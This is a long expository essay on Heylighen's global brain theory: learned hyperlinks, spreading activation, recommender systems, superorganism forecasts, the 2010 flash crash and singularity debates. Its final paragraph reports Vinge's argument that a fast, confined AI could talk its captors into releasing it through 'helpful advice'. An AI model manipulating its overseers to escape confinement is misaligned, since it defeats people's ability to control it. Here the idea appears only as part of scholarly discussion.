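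Learning was fast partly because people tend to click near the top of a list, so a link that gets ahead attracts more clicks and moves further ahead. In the first run, this feedback also led almost every path into one cluster of closely linked words, and words outside it had too few visitors to develop good links. The symmetry rule reduced the problem by creating links that led back out of the cluster.

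An early lead might also result only from the random starting weights. Bollen and Heylighen compared the two runs, which had different starting weights and participants, and found that the groups of related words overlapped by 76%. They considered this inconclusive. The second run also had an extra rule, so the comparison cannot show how much of the remaining difference was due to chance.

In the second network they found nine groups of words, to which they gave names such as "Time" (day, week, century) and "Control" (authority, power, influence). They thought nearly all the words were in the right group, but the groups contain only 83 of the 150 words, and some of the groupings are odd. "Man" and "boy" are with "life" and "health", while "woman", "girl" and "wife" are with "love", "house" and "bed" (though "father" is in that group too). This could be an accident, but a network that learns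 from its users can also pick up their prejudices.

Heylighen later tested how well the weights matched people's associations by comparing them with published lists of the words people think of in response to other words. The correlations were positive, but the two sets of data overlapped too little for a reliable test. Bollen then ran a smaller experiment with the 40 most frequent Dutch nouns. Flemish psychology students drew connections between the words they considered related, and the average of their drawings correlated strongly with a network that had learned from clicks. This is better evidence, at least for common nouns and for people who are trying to pick the closest association. On the web, people click for many other reasons, and some have an interest in getting others to click.

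The experiment also ran in a single program on a single server. To use the transitivity rule on the real web, the server holding page C would need the addresses of the last two pages the reader had visited, so that it could report back to the server holding A. Browsers already sent the address of the last page, and Bollen and Heylighen wanted them to send the one before it too. To protect privacy, the major browsers now send less than they did then. A new website normally receives only the address of the site a visitor came from, not the exact page.

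### Thinking as spreading activation

Even with good weights, a web of this kind is only a memory. To make it "think", Heylighen and Bollen turned to spreading activation, a model from psychology in which activating one concept partly activates the concepts linked to it. Let M_ij be the weight of the link from word i to word j, and let a_i(t) be the activation of word i after t steps. Then

$$a_j(t+1) = \sum_i a_i(t)\,M_{ij}, \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad \mathbf{a}(t+1) = \mathbf{a}(t)\,M$$

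Suppose a user enters "control" and "society", which both start with an activation of 1. In this example, with invented weights, "control" links to "power" at 0.5 and to "government" at 0.4, and "society" links to "state" at 0.5 and to "government" at 0.4. After one step, "power" and "state" have 0.5 each and "government" has 0.8, so "government" is the best match for the two words together even though it is not the closest associate of either.

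The trained network of 150 nouns gave "government" for this pair and "office" for "work", "room" and "paper". Heylighen (1997), in *Towards a Global Brain*, compares this to a French television game in which players guess a word from clues. He writes that, within its vocabulary, the network played about as well as a person, but he gives no scores.

The number of steps matters. In a well-connected network, if activation keeps spreading without new input, the relative activations settle into a pattern that depends on the network and hardly at all on the question. One solution is to feed the question in again at every step. If **s** is the input and d is the fraction of activation that is passed on, the activations settle at

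$$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{s} + d\,\mathbf{a}\,M$$

This is also the formula for PageRank, if each page divides its weight equally among its links and receives the same input of 1 − d. So PageRank is a kind of spreading activation that starts from all pages equally, whatever the searcher has asked.

Heylighen and Bollen wanted to use spreading activation for much harder questions. They imagined someone whose dog keeps licking a mirror. A keyword search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" would miss a document about animals that like to touch glass. Spreading activation could find it by moving from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass". Software agents, small programs that travel from server to server, would do the spreading. At each promising link, an agent would copy itself and pass part of its activation to the copy. Copying would stop once the activation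 fell below a threshold, so that the agents didn't flood the network.

They argued that this would bring the web to the level that Turchin called thinking, because it could combine concepts that nobody had linked before. They expected a further level at which the web would discover new rules. If most documented mirror-licking dogs turned out to have a certain nervous disease, it might infer that mirror-licking was a symptom. But owners rarely take healthy dogs to the vet, so the documented cases would include too many sick ones. Spreading activation measures how closely things are connected and provides no check on whether a conclusion is true. (Search engines now cope well with questions like the one about the dog, but they do it with language models trained on the web's text instead of with learned hyperlinks.)

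Heylighen and Bollen also suggested that the web could detect gaps in its knowledge and send questions to the people most likely to know the answers. Users would have to contribute some knowledge in return. This requirement would deal with free riders, but somebody would have to enforce it.

### Readers at Los Alamos

Bollen continued this work at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, whose research library was developing recommender systems that learned from readers' requests. Bollen and Rocha (2000), in *An Adaptive Systems Approach to the Implementation and Evaluation of Digital Library*, proposed a method for evaluating such systems, based on the knowledge a community of users shares.

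Two years later, Bollen and Luce applied Hebb's idea to the library's records. Whenever the same reader requested two documents in quick succession (within an hour, in their example), their program strengthened the connection between them. The log they analysed, from 1998, contained 31,992 requests by 1,842 readers for 17,896 documents. Fewer than two requests per document is very little to learn from. For these first tests, they built a network of the 472 journals in which the documents had appeared.

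Bollen and Luce then scored each journal by its number of connections and compared the result with its impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite its recent articles on average. The two correlated only weakly, and they concluded that librarians should be cautious about using impact factors to judge what their own readers need. This is sensible advice, but some of the difference may reflect size, because an impact factor is an average per article, whereas a journal that publishes thousands of articles has more chances to become connected. Bollen and Luce intended their results to help the library evaluate its collection, and the results don't show whether learned links would lead a physicist to better papers.

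### Goertzel's web of intelligent programs

In the Brussels design, people supply the knowledge, and the software collects and rearranges it. The American mathematician Ben Goertzel instead proposed in 1996 that a "WorldWideBrain" would emerge from a community of intelligent programs spread across the web, according to Heylighen's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*.

Goertzel expected this mind to be separate from people at first, and thought it might be five to twenty years away. People would consult it through their computers and later merge with it, either through implants or simply by doing more and more of their work and leisure online. His company, IntelliGenesis, developed software called Webmind that was meant to run on the internal networks of many organizations, but the company closed in 2001. (Goertzel later proposed offer networks, a system for matching exchanges without money.)

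Heylighen complained that none of the proposals he had read was very clear about how the network would learn, think, solve problems or discover new concepts. This is a fair objection to Goertzel's proposal, which needed intelligent programs that nobody then knew how to write. Such programs could still, in principle, solve problems that no person had solved, while a network that learns only from clicks is limited to what its users know. But the more intelligent each program is by itself, the harder it is to show that the network adds anything.

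In 1996 Heylighen brought together researchers interested in these questions in the Global Brain Group, which began as a mailing list. Its members included Turchin, Russell, Mayer-Kress, Goertzel and Gregory Stock, who had described humanity and its technology as a superorganism in his book *Metaman* (1993). They largely agreed that the web would become intelligent and draw people into it. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because only people who had published on the idea could join.

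They disagreed more about human nature. Russell feared that a global brain made of selfish people would be insane, and compared humanity to a cancer that kills its host. Stock thought selfishness was natural and that modern society was doing well despite it. Mayer-Kress expected better communication to make self-interested people and nations cooperate, much as citizens pay taxes once they see that they benefit from the state. But taxpayers also know that the state will punish them if they do not pay.

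### What engineers built

Bollen and Heylighen's rules never spread to the web as a whole. *Time-Scales, Meaning, and Availability of Information in a Global Brain* (2003), by Gershenson, Mayer-Kress and colleagues, compared the Internet to an infant's brain, which cannot easily tell useful information from noise. Most searches still relied on keywords, so someone looking for "complex systems" might find an office complex. The researchers expected the network to mature as a brain does, by losing connections.

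By then Google was already using PageRank to improve on keyword search. PageRank relied on the links that people put in their pages, while the Brussels rules were designed to learn from readers. Google later learned from readers too, in a way close to the frequency rule. At its antitrust trial in 2023, the Google executive Pandu Nayak testified that a system called Navboost used 13 months of data on which search results people had clicked.

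Collaborative filtering comes closer to the original design. It recommends things to a person that people with similar tastes have liked. Researchers had working systems by 1994, before the word experiment began, and by the late 1990s Amazon was listing books that the same customers had bought. A simple version measures the link from item i to item j as the share of people choosing i who also chose j:

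$$M_{ij} = \frac{N(i \text{ and } j)}{N(i)}$$

Heylighen applied the same formula to words, using counts of web pages from Google. The link from "penguin" to "ice" was 0.066 and the reverse link was 0.010, because far more pages mention ice than penguins. A bookshop has the same asymmetry, since many people who buy a biography of a minor poet may also own a bestseller, but few of the bestseller's buyers own the biography.

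Heylighen also lists wikis among the technologies that build on the knowledge of all the web's users. Users of Wikipedia, which started in 2001, improve its links by discussing and editing them rather than through automatic weights. Bollen and Heylighen's basic rules gave every click the same value, whereas one well-informed Wikipedia editor can remove a link that a thousand people have carelessly clicked on, and can explain why.

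Much of what they wanted therefore exists, although engineers developed most of it independently. The learning itself, however, is largely centralized. Their rules would have let each server adjust its own links, whereas a modern recommender system usually learns from data that one company has gathered about its own users.

### Whose goal the rule serves

Heylighen noticed in 2001 that if clicks were rewarded, a page with an attractive title would keep gaining weight even if it disappointed everyone who opened it. He suggested measuring how long people stayed. Visits of up to about five seconds would count for nothing, longer ones would count for more, and the reward would level off after a few minutes, because someone who leaves a page open for an hour may not be reading it.

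YouTube made a similar change in 2012, when it began to favour videos that kept people watching over videos that merely attracted clicks. But longer viewing gives YouTube more room to sell advertisements, so it had little commercial reason to stop counting viewing time after a few minutes. An example with invented numbers shows how much such a limit matters. A hundred people finish reading about back pain. Sixty choose a page of exercises and spend 3 minutes on it, and forty choose a series of alarming videos and watch for 20 minutes.

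| What the rule rewards | Exercises | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 60 | 40 |
| Minutes, up to a limit of 3 per person | 180 | 120 |
| All minutes | 180 | 800 |

People make the same choices in every row, but the videos rank first only when the system counts every minute. Being at the top of the list will then bring them more clicks, the same feedback that made the word network learn so quickly. The system would still be learning from its users, in this case how to keep them watching.

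The numbers do not measure which option helped anyone's back more. Companies can ask people directly, as YouTube does in surveys about whether a video was worth their time. They have some reason to care about the answers, since dissatisfied users may leave, but they also decide how much the answers count.

A rule that serves the user's choices can also cause trouble. Some critics said that Bollen and Heylighen's rules would favour conventional wisdom. Bollen and Heylighen replied that specialized or controversial pages attract readers with a special interest, who are likely to know the subject and create good links. This argument is convincing for pages on quantum mechanics, but the readers most interested in a page claiming that vaccines contain microchips are often those who believe it, and their clicks would connect it to more pages like it.

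Heylighen and Bollen recognized in 1996 that a shared brain would not automatically give people shared goals, and they saw huge obstacles to reconciling the interests of everyone on the web. Commercial platforms did not have to reconcile those interests, because their owners could choose what the system should maximize. Since 2023, the European Union has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use a profile of the user, but the platforms still decide what that version ranks highly.

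## Heylighen's global superorganism and its forecasts, 2002 to 2007

Between 2002 and 2007 Heylighen shifted his focus from the web to the society that uses it. In several papers he treated the world as one living system and predicted how it would develop. The longest, *The Global Superorganism*, allows 10 to 20 years from 2007 for most of the predicted changes, and nearly all of that time has now passed.

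### A society that makes its own parts

Heylighen needed a definition of life that did not mention DNA, so he took one from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called living systems *autopoietic*, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces its own components, as a cell's molecules build and repair its other molecules. In society, people use tools to make more tools, and farms, hospitals and schools help them produce more people. Societies rarely reproduce, but Heylighen points out that a childless aunt is still alive.

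The definition also requires closure, meaning that every organized component must come from inside the system. Countries fail this test because they import cars, workers and ideas, so Heylighen concludes that only global society as a whole is truly autopoietic. The test is odd because the world passes it mainly by having no neighbours to import from, and an isolated tribe that makes its own tools passes it more easily than Germany does. Maturana and Varela wanted to keep the term "autopoietic" for biological organisms. Heylighen relaxes the requirement into a matter of degree and says that what matters is how useful it is to model society as an organism. This standard is easier to meet, but it still requires the model to yield good predictions that simpler theories do not.

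For the organism's parts, he adapted a list by the American systems theorist James Grier Miller, who had divided all living systems, from cells to societies, into functions. Some functions process matter and energy. Warehouses, for example, do the job of body fat. The others process information:

| Function | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Sense organs | Reporters, researchers, polls, satellites |
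| Decoder | Perception | Experts, politicians, public opinion |
| Channel and net | Nerves | Telephone, post, mass media |
| Associator | Learning at synapses | Scientific discovery, social learning |
| Memory | Stored connections | Libraries, schools |
| Decider | Higher brain functions | Governments, markets, voters |
| Effector | Nerves that activate muscles | Executives, engineers, drivers |

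Almost any organization fits this list, including a ship, which has lookouts, charts, a captain and a crew but is not alive. The list was more useful for identifying which functions machines had not yet taken over. In 2007 Heylighen thought the Internet already handled memory and communication well and was starting to handle sensing, decoding and acting. The associator and the decider, the two functions closest to thinking, were harder to automate.

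### The market as a thermostat

According to William Powers's perceptual control theory, an organism acts to bring what it perceives closer to a preferred state, as a person shivers when their body temperature drops. A good controller also amplifies, so that a small deviation sets off a large correction. Powers saw no goal or perception at the level of society, but Heylighen disagreed and used the theory to argue that a market is such a controller, even though nobody is in charge of it. Demand is the goal, the price registers the deviation, and production is the action.

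Suppose that people in a region buy 100 crates of eggs a week at €10 each, until a disease among the hens leaves farmers 30 crates short. If each missing crate adds 10 cents to the price, it rises to €13. Farmers respond by raising more hens, which take about five months to start laying. Let k be the number of crates they add for each crate that was missing, and let e be the shortage. If the disease persists, then in each round

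$$e_{n+1} = 30 - k\,e_n$$

With k = 0.5, the shortage goes from 30 crates to 15, then 22.5, then 18.75, and settles at 20, with a price of €12. The final shortage is 30/(1 + k), so a stronger response leaves a smaller one, but the market only settles if k is less than 1. With k = 1.2, a shortage of 30 turns into a surplus of 6, then a shortage of 37, a surplus of 15 and a shortage of 48, because farmers keep reacting to a price that is five months old. Pig farmers have long suffered from cycles like this. Heylighen expected smoother trade to keep markets closer to equilibrium. It does if it shortens the delay, but if it only makes everyone react more strongly, it can push markets further from equilibrium.

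The market also differs from a thermostat, whose setting stays the same when the room gets cold. At €12 a crate, people buy only 80 crates, so supply matches demand, but they eat a fifth fewer eggs than before. The market met its goal partly because the goal itself fell. Powers was therefore too quick to deny that society contains control loops, but keeping people fed is not the goal of this one.

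Heylighen did not think markets could run everything. He wanted governments to correct for pollution and speculative bubbles from outside the market, through taxes, rules and subsidies.

### Doing more with less

The driving force in Heylighen's theory is *ephemeralization*, the American designer Buckminster Fuller's word for doing ever more with ever less matter, energy and time. In any competition, those who get more out of the same resources tend to win, and the others have to copy them or give up. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen cites a 75% fall in the real price of food over half a century. Greater efficiency also frees time and money for inventions that increase it further.

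He describes the result as a loss of friction. A push on the first in a row of billiard balls may travel through a dozen of them, but in a row of soft clay balls it stops almost at once. If each link in a chain of causes passes on half of the effect, less than 1% is left after seven links, but if each passes on 90%, it takes 44 links to fall that far. Lower friction is why a poor harvest in one country can now put people out of work in another.

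Longer chains also bring people into contact with more strangers, whose aims conflict with their own. Heylighen calls this *social friction*. It wastes resources too, so he expects evolution to favour rules that reduce it, such as priority at a crossing. Such rules can start without agreement, through stigmergy. For example, an animal flattens the grass as it crosses a field, others follow because the going is easier, and a path forms. Once there is a network of paths, it guides the animals more than they shape it. Heylighen calls such a shared environment a *mediator*, and he expected the Internet to become one for the whole world.

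Heylighen thought this would get around the problem of free riders, because an animal and a path need different things and so do not compete. That is true of paths, which improve when animals use them, but other shared environments wear out with use. Every boat that fished for cod off Newfoundland left fewer fish for the rest, until the stock collapsed and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Heylighen writes that unsustainable interactions will eventually be eliminated, but this one ended only after most of the cod were gone.

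### Putting a date on the acceleration

To describe the acceleration mathematically, Heylighen borrowed a model of world population by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. N is the number of people, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a\,(bT - N)\,N \qquad\qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = c\,N\,T$$

Here bT is the number of people that the technology of the day can support. In the first equation, population grows until it reaches that limit. In the second, technology grows faster when there are more people to invent things and more technology to build on. Over time the ratio of N to T settles at ab/(a + c), and the two equations then reduce to dN/dt = cN², the equation for hyperbolic growth.

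In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated such a curve and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026. A simple version that passes through the 3 billion people of 1960 and becomes infinite on that day gives these figures:

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
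| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

Korotayev's group reported that the model explains over 99% of the variation from 500 BC to 1962. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation comes from the last few centuries and the ancient figures are rough estimates, but the fit up to 1960 is good. After that, the first equation failed because it assumes that people have as many children as technology can support, and families became smaller as they became richer.

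Heylighen knew this, and suggested that the hyperbolic growth had moved from the number of people to "human potential", meaning their health, education and wealth. His equations do not give hyperbolic growth once the population stops growing. If N levels off at 10 billion, the second equation, with the value of c from the curve above, makes technology grow exponentially at 5% a year, with no singularity.

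To get the singularity back, human potential has to rise with technology. Suppose it is proportional to T raised to some power ε. If technology is now growing at a rate g, the singularity arrives after

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\, g} \text{ years}$$

With growth of 2% a year, that is 50 years if ε is 1 and 500 years if ε is 0.1. So the date depends on a number that Heylighen does not estimate. He concedes that human potential is hard to quantify. (Machines that do research would make a high ε more plausible, since better technology would then mean more researchers.)

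He also points to the speed of communication. By his estimate, a letter that took a month by horse moved information at 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried 3, computer links in the 1960s carried 300, and optical cables carry billions. But the first figure is for one letter and the last is for a whole cable. A courier with a thousand letters would have moved 30 bits per second, ten times as much as the telegraph.

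Heylighen proposed productivity as a measure of the acceleration. In the United States, output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 but only about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, whereas hyperbolic growth requires the rate to rise. Heylighen (2002), in *Complexity and Information Overload in Society*, had already discussed why computers took so long to show up in productivity figures. He attributed the delay partly to computers producing more information than people can take in, since a person can keep only about seven items in mind at once.

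Other authors dated the singularity anywhere from 2005 to about 2060, and Heylighen took roughly 2040 as the middle. He put little weight on that date and more on his expectation of a "momentous change", probably within his own lifetime.

### The flash crash of 2010

Heylighen conceded that a world with less friction is also more dangerous, because harmful things spread as easily as useful ones. In his example, every infected computer infects one more each day. A virus that starts on one machine reaches about a thousand in ten days and a million in twenty, so a response that takes ten days to organize comes in time. On a network ten times as fast, the virus reaches a million machines in two days. In January 2003, nine months after he wrote this, the Slammer worm spread within ten minutes to most of the computers it could infect.

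A small loss of friction can push a disturbance past the threshold between fading and growing exponentially. Suppose every event affects two others. If each link passes on 45% of the effect, the total shrinks by a tenth at every step and falls to 12% of its original size after twenty steps. At 55%, the total grows by a tenth at every step and reaches almost seven times its original size after twenty.

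Heylighen's financial example was the crash of Monday, 19 October 1987, which he calls Black Wednesday. Computer programs sold shares because prices were falling, which made them fall further. A faster and better documented crash came on 6 May 2010, when worries about European debt had already made markets nervous. An investment firm, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, according to the US regulators' report on the 2010 crash.

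The program's rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. But many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose computers resold the contracts almost at once, and that added to the volume. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within a minute, and that B is everyone else's trading. Volume V then follows

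$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,m\,V_t$$

Volume settles down if m is less than about 11, but above that it grows every minute and the program sells ever faster. At the worst point, high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly with one another, and there were hardly any new buyers.

Meanwhile, most other participants had stopped trading because the sudden price change had triggered their automatic risk limits, according to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021). In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, describes how traders who exploit price differences between markets then spread the disruption within minutes. At its low, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its opening level. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary loss at $1 trillion.

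A safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011), an educational institute for the financial industry, notes that the pause came exactly when the contract hit its low for the day. Prices recovered afterward, and the Dow closed down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though sharp falls sometimes reverse by themselves.

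Several traders disputed the regulators' account, telling Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the big sale did not cause the crash. The seller said in its defence that its trades made up only about 1% of that day's volume. It also sold more than half of its contracts after prices had begun to recover. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in the United States to manipulating the same market with orders he never meant to carry out. Nobody has suggested that American companies really lost a trillion dollars in value and regained it within the hour. Whatever started the fall, fast programs reacting to one another made it much worse, as one would expect from Heylighen's argument.

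*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) refers to a set of 18,520 much smaller events of the same kind. Such events could also happen among AI agents that buy and sell on people's behalf.

Heylighen expected such dangers to lead to new controls. When animals evolved a bloodstream, microbes could travel faster, and white blood cells evolved to catch them. Financial regulators responded to the 2010 flash crash by requiring automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. On 24 August 2015 there were nearly 1,300 of these pauses, which made it harder to tell what many funds were worth, and regulators had to adjust the rules again. White blood cells improved through natural selection among countless animals, most of which were lost, but Heylighen and Campbell had already noted that no such selection works on whole worlds.

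### Freedom inside a superorganism

Heylighen writes that the most common objection to the model is that it promotes totalitarianism in disguise. He replies that the Soviet Union was nothing like the system he has in mind, because it lacked feedback. Its planners had to calculate how many shoes the population needed, and they paid little attention to what happened after they gave their orders.

Heylighen's main argument comes from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose *law of requisite variety* holds that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as in the problems it faces. A headquarters with ten standard responses cannot deal with a hundred kinds of trouble, so it does better to let people on the spot decide. His example is a hospital that hires a cleaning firm. The managers say which rooms should be clean and check that they are, and the cleaners choose their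 methods. A superorganism that made everyone think alike would lose the variety it needs.

This is a good argument against micromanagement, but the cleaners can choose only how to do the job, not what the job is. Armies often let officers decide in the same way how to take a hill but not whether to take it. A society could give people a lot of this kind of freedom and still dictate their goals.

Lower friction also makes central control easier. The East German secret police needed about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million. Cameras and software can now do much of that work for far less money. Heylighen predicts that efficiency will reduce the need for central control, but he does not say why this effect should outweigh the lower cost of such control.

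He also argues that integration mainly restricts the powerful, because interdependent organizations cannot easily dominate one another. But dependence is often one-sided. Thousands of small shops may depend on an online marketplace that would lose little if any one of them left. Heylighen himself predicts that global competition will leave fewer suppliers of each product and perhaps some worldwide monopolies.

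Heylighen (2002) addressed surveillance in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, writing that a learning web needs data only on how often people in general do things, and that each user's profile would stay on the user's own computer. That was technically possible, but the large platforms kept the profiles and built their businesses on them.

Heylighen also expected the free flow of information to make it harder for authoritarian regimes to suppress their people. According to Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, freedom in the world declined every year from 2006 to 2024. These ratings don't show that the Internet caused the decline, and many countries are still freer than they were in 1980. But China censors heavily while having over a billion Internet users and trading with nearly every country, so a country can evidently integrate its economy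 with the rest of the world without letting information flow freely.

### The forecasts in 2026

Heylighen thought the superorganism model was useful because it suggested specific predictions. He said one failed prediction should only make people think harder, but several would be "sufficient ground to abandon the model".

Heylighen predicted a fully automatic distribution network, the equivalent of the body's blood vessels. Robots would load containers in warehouses, and conveyor belts would carry them through tunnels to the basement of the customer's house. The Netherlands was already testing prototypes. No city has built such a network. Swiss law has permitted an underground freight system since 2022, but goods there still travel by road and rail. Automation has gone furthest inside warehouses, where Amazon had a million robots by mid-2025. A person in a van usually still brings the parcel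 to the door. A warehouse robot saves its owner money from the first day, but a tunnel is of little use until it reaches many homes. Heylighen compared the network's cost with that of roads and sewers, but governments paid for most of those.

Heylighen's forecast of a computer immune system was more accurate. He imagined software that would recognize intruders as white blood cells do, by distinguishing what belongs to the system from what does not. Many companies now use programs that learn the normal pattern of activity and block deviations from it, and the British firm Darktrace sold one as the "Enterprise Immune System". Automated systems are also beginning to repair flaws. In a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, they found 54 of 63 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, and patched 43 of them.

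But there are many competing products rather than one system, and serious attacks still get through. One stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks in 2025. The defences can also damage what they protect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, in something like an autoimmune reaction. The forecast was mostly right, though Heylighen could have predicted this side effect from his own argument about friction.

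Heylighen predicted a global consensus on values and standards for two reasons. He argued that people tend to choose the option they encounter most often, so with fast worldwide communication one standard should soon replace the others. He also held that people everywhere already agree on basic values such as health, honesty, freedom and equality.

The World Values Survey, whose eighth round runs from 2024 to 2026, asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, divorce and raising children. An analysis published in 2024 took 40 questions from the first seven rounds, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries had moved further apart on 27 of the 40. The spread between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who said obedience was an important quality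 in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

The gaps widened fastest in the early rounds and levelled off after about 2005, so there is little reason to blame the Internet. But the data show no worldwide convergence in the Internet years either. Heylighen could reply that every culture still condemns murder and theft, and that divorce is one of the "concrete dos and don'ts" on which he allowed for disagreement. That would answer only part of the objection, because he counted freedom among the universal values, and the countries diverged most on how much freedom individuals should have.

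Heylighen was right about technical standards. Nearly all new phones now use the same type of charging socket, for instance. But a charger becomes more useful when other people have the same kind, and people have no such practical reason to share the views on divorce held abroad.

In 2002 Heylighen also predicted that the global brain would reduce economic instability and make war more difficult. A worldwide financial crisis followed in 2008, and in 2024 researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most in their records, which begin in 1946. His forecast that poorer countries would get online soon after rich ones has been more accurate. About a fifth of the world's people used the Internet in 2007 and about three quarters did in 2025, though only about a quarter of people in the poorest countries did.

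By Heylighen's own standard, his failed forecasts about distribution, values, war and economic stability justify looking for a better model. But he expected the superorganism itself to become clear enough for everyone to recognize by the middle of the century, so that forecast is still open.

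## Will superintelligence be one machine or a network? The dispute of 1993 to 2015

Heylighen expected the leap in intelligence to come from the whole network of people and machines, while most others who forecast such a leap expected it to come from an AI. They disagreed over whether a machine could become highly intelligent without living in the world as people do, and whether it could then keep improving itself. The AI systems of the past decade provide a good deal of evidence on both questions.

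### Vinge's four routes

Vernor Vinge, who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, thought it could begin without a self-improving AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer; large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up"; the link between person and computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge expected one of these to succeed within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

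Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI, because people already have the abilities that are hardest to develop. One project he suggested was using the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of the day would break down under their own complexity without the advice administrators got there. Usenet was a good example of distributed problem-solving, but the administrators read one another's answers and then each repaired their own machines. Vinge doesn't explain how more exchanges of this kind would produce a single mind.

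He also called a human-like mind running at enormous speed only weakly superhuman, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run very fast, would add up to any human insight. One could ask the same about a billion dogs in a network. The comparison is not decisive, because people have language and science, which let them build on one another's results. Still, it is a reason to doubt that connecting more people must eventually produce a better kind of thinking and not just more thinking.

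Vinge had hoped that the human routes would be safer than AI, but concluded that he could not be sure. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign, because people carry "millions of years of evolutionary baggage" that makes competition deadly.

### A basement or an economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a takeoff would happen in one place or everywhere. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI able to rewrite its own code. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and it could overtake the rest of the world within weeks or hours. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died out when each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly less than one further atom to split, but it doubled every two minutes when that average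 reached 1.0006.

Hanson replied that growth has nearly always come from many small innovations, which spread through trade and copying before any one group can pull far ahead. He also expected something like a singularity, but one that took place across a whole economy. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years or so once they farmed, and every 15 years after industrialization. Another jump of that size could cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

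Events so far have not fully matched either prediction. Several companies, each with thousands of employees and many billions of dollars' worth of chips, have stayed within months of one another, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a team in a basement. But Hanson had expected AI developers to trade many specialized parts, and a single trained model now translates, programs and does mathematics, which better fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on general methods.

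### Chalmers's argument

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers restated the case for an intelligence explosion as a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

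1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise carries the condition that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war could prevent this, and so could a decision not to build such machines.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a kind of machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. For the second, he argues that a method that produces AI can usually be extended a little, for instance with more computing power or further training. The third relies on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that is better than people at everything intellectual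 could design one better than itself. This assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He considers it the most promising target for critics.

The process could accelerate sharply if each machine also ran faster than the last. Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor needs only one year for the next design, and the one after that needs six months. However many generations follow, the total stays below four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop this before speed or intelligence became infinite, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the limit.

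The three premises don't require the AI to be one machine. A community of programs would also satisfy them. But the argument leaves out any role for people after the first step, and Heylighen disagreed with it on this point. In his reply to his critics, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers counts about seven of the 26 commentaries as wholly sceptical, including Heylighen's.

### A brain in a vat

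The title of Heylighen's 2012 commentary, "A brain in a vat cannot break out", refers both to a philosophers' thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank and to Chalmers's suggestion that researchers might develop AI safely inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. Vinge had argued that confinement would fail because an AI that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually give them "helpful advice" that led to its release. Heylighen thought a confined AI would never become intelligent enough to try to escape.

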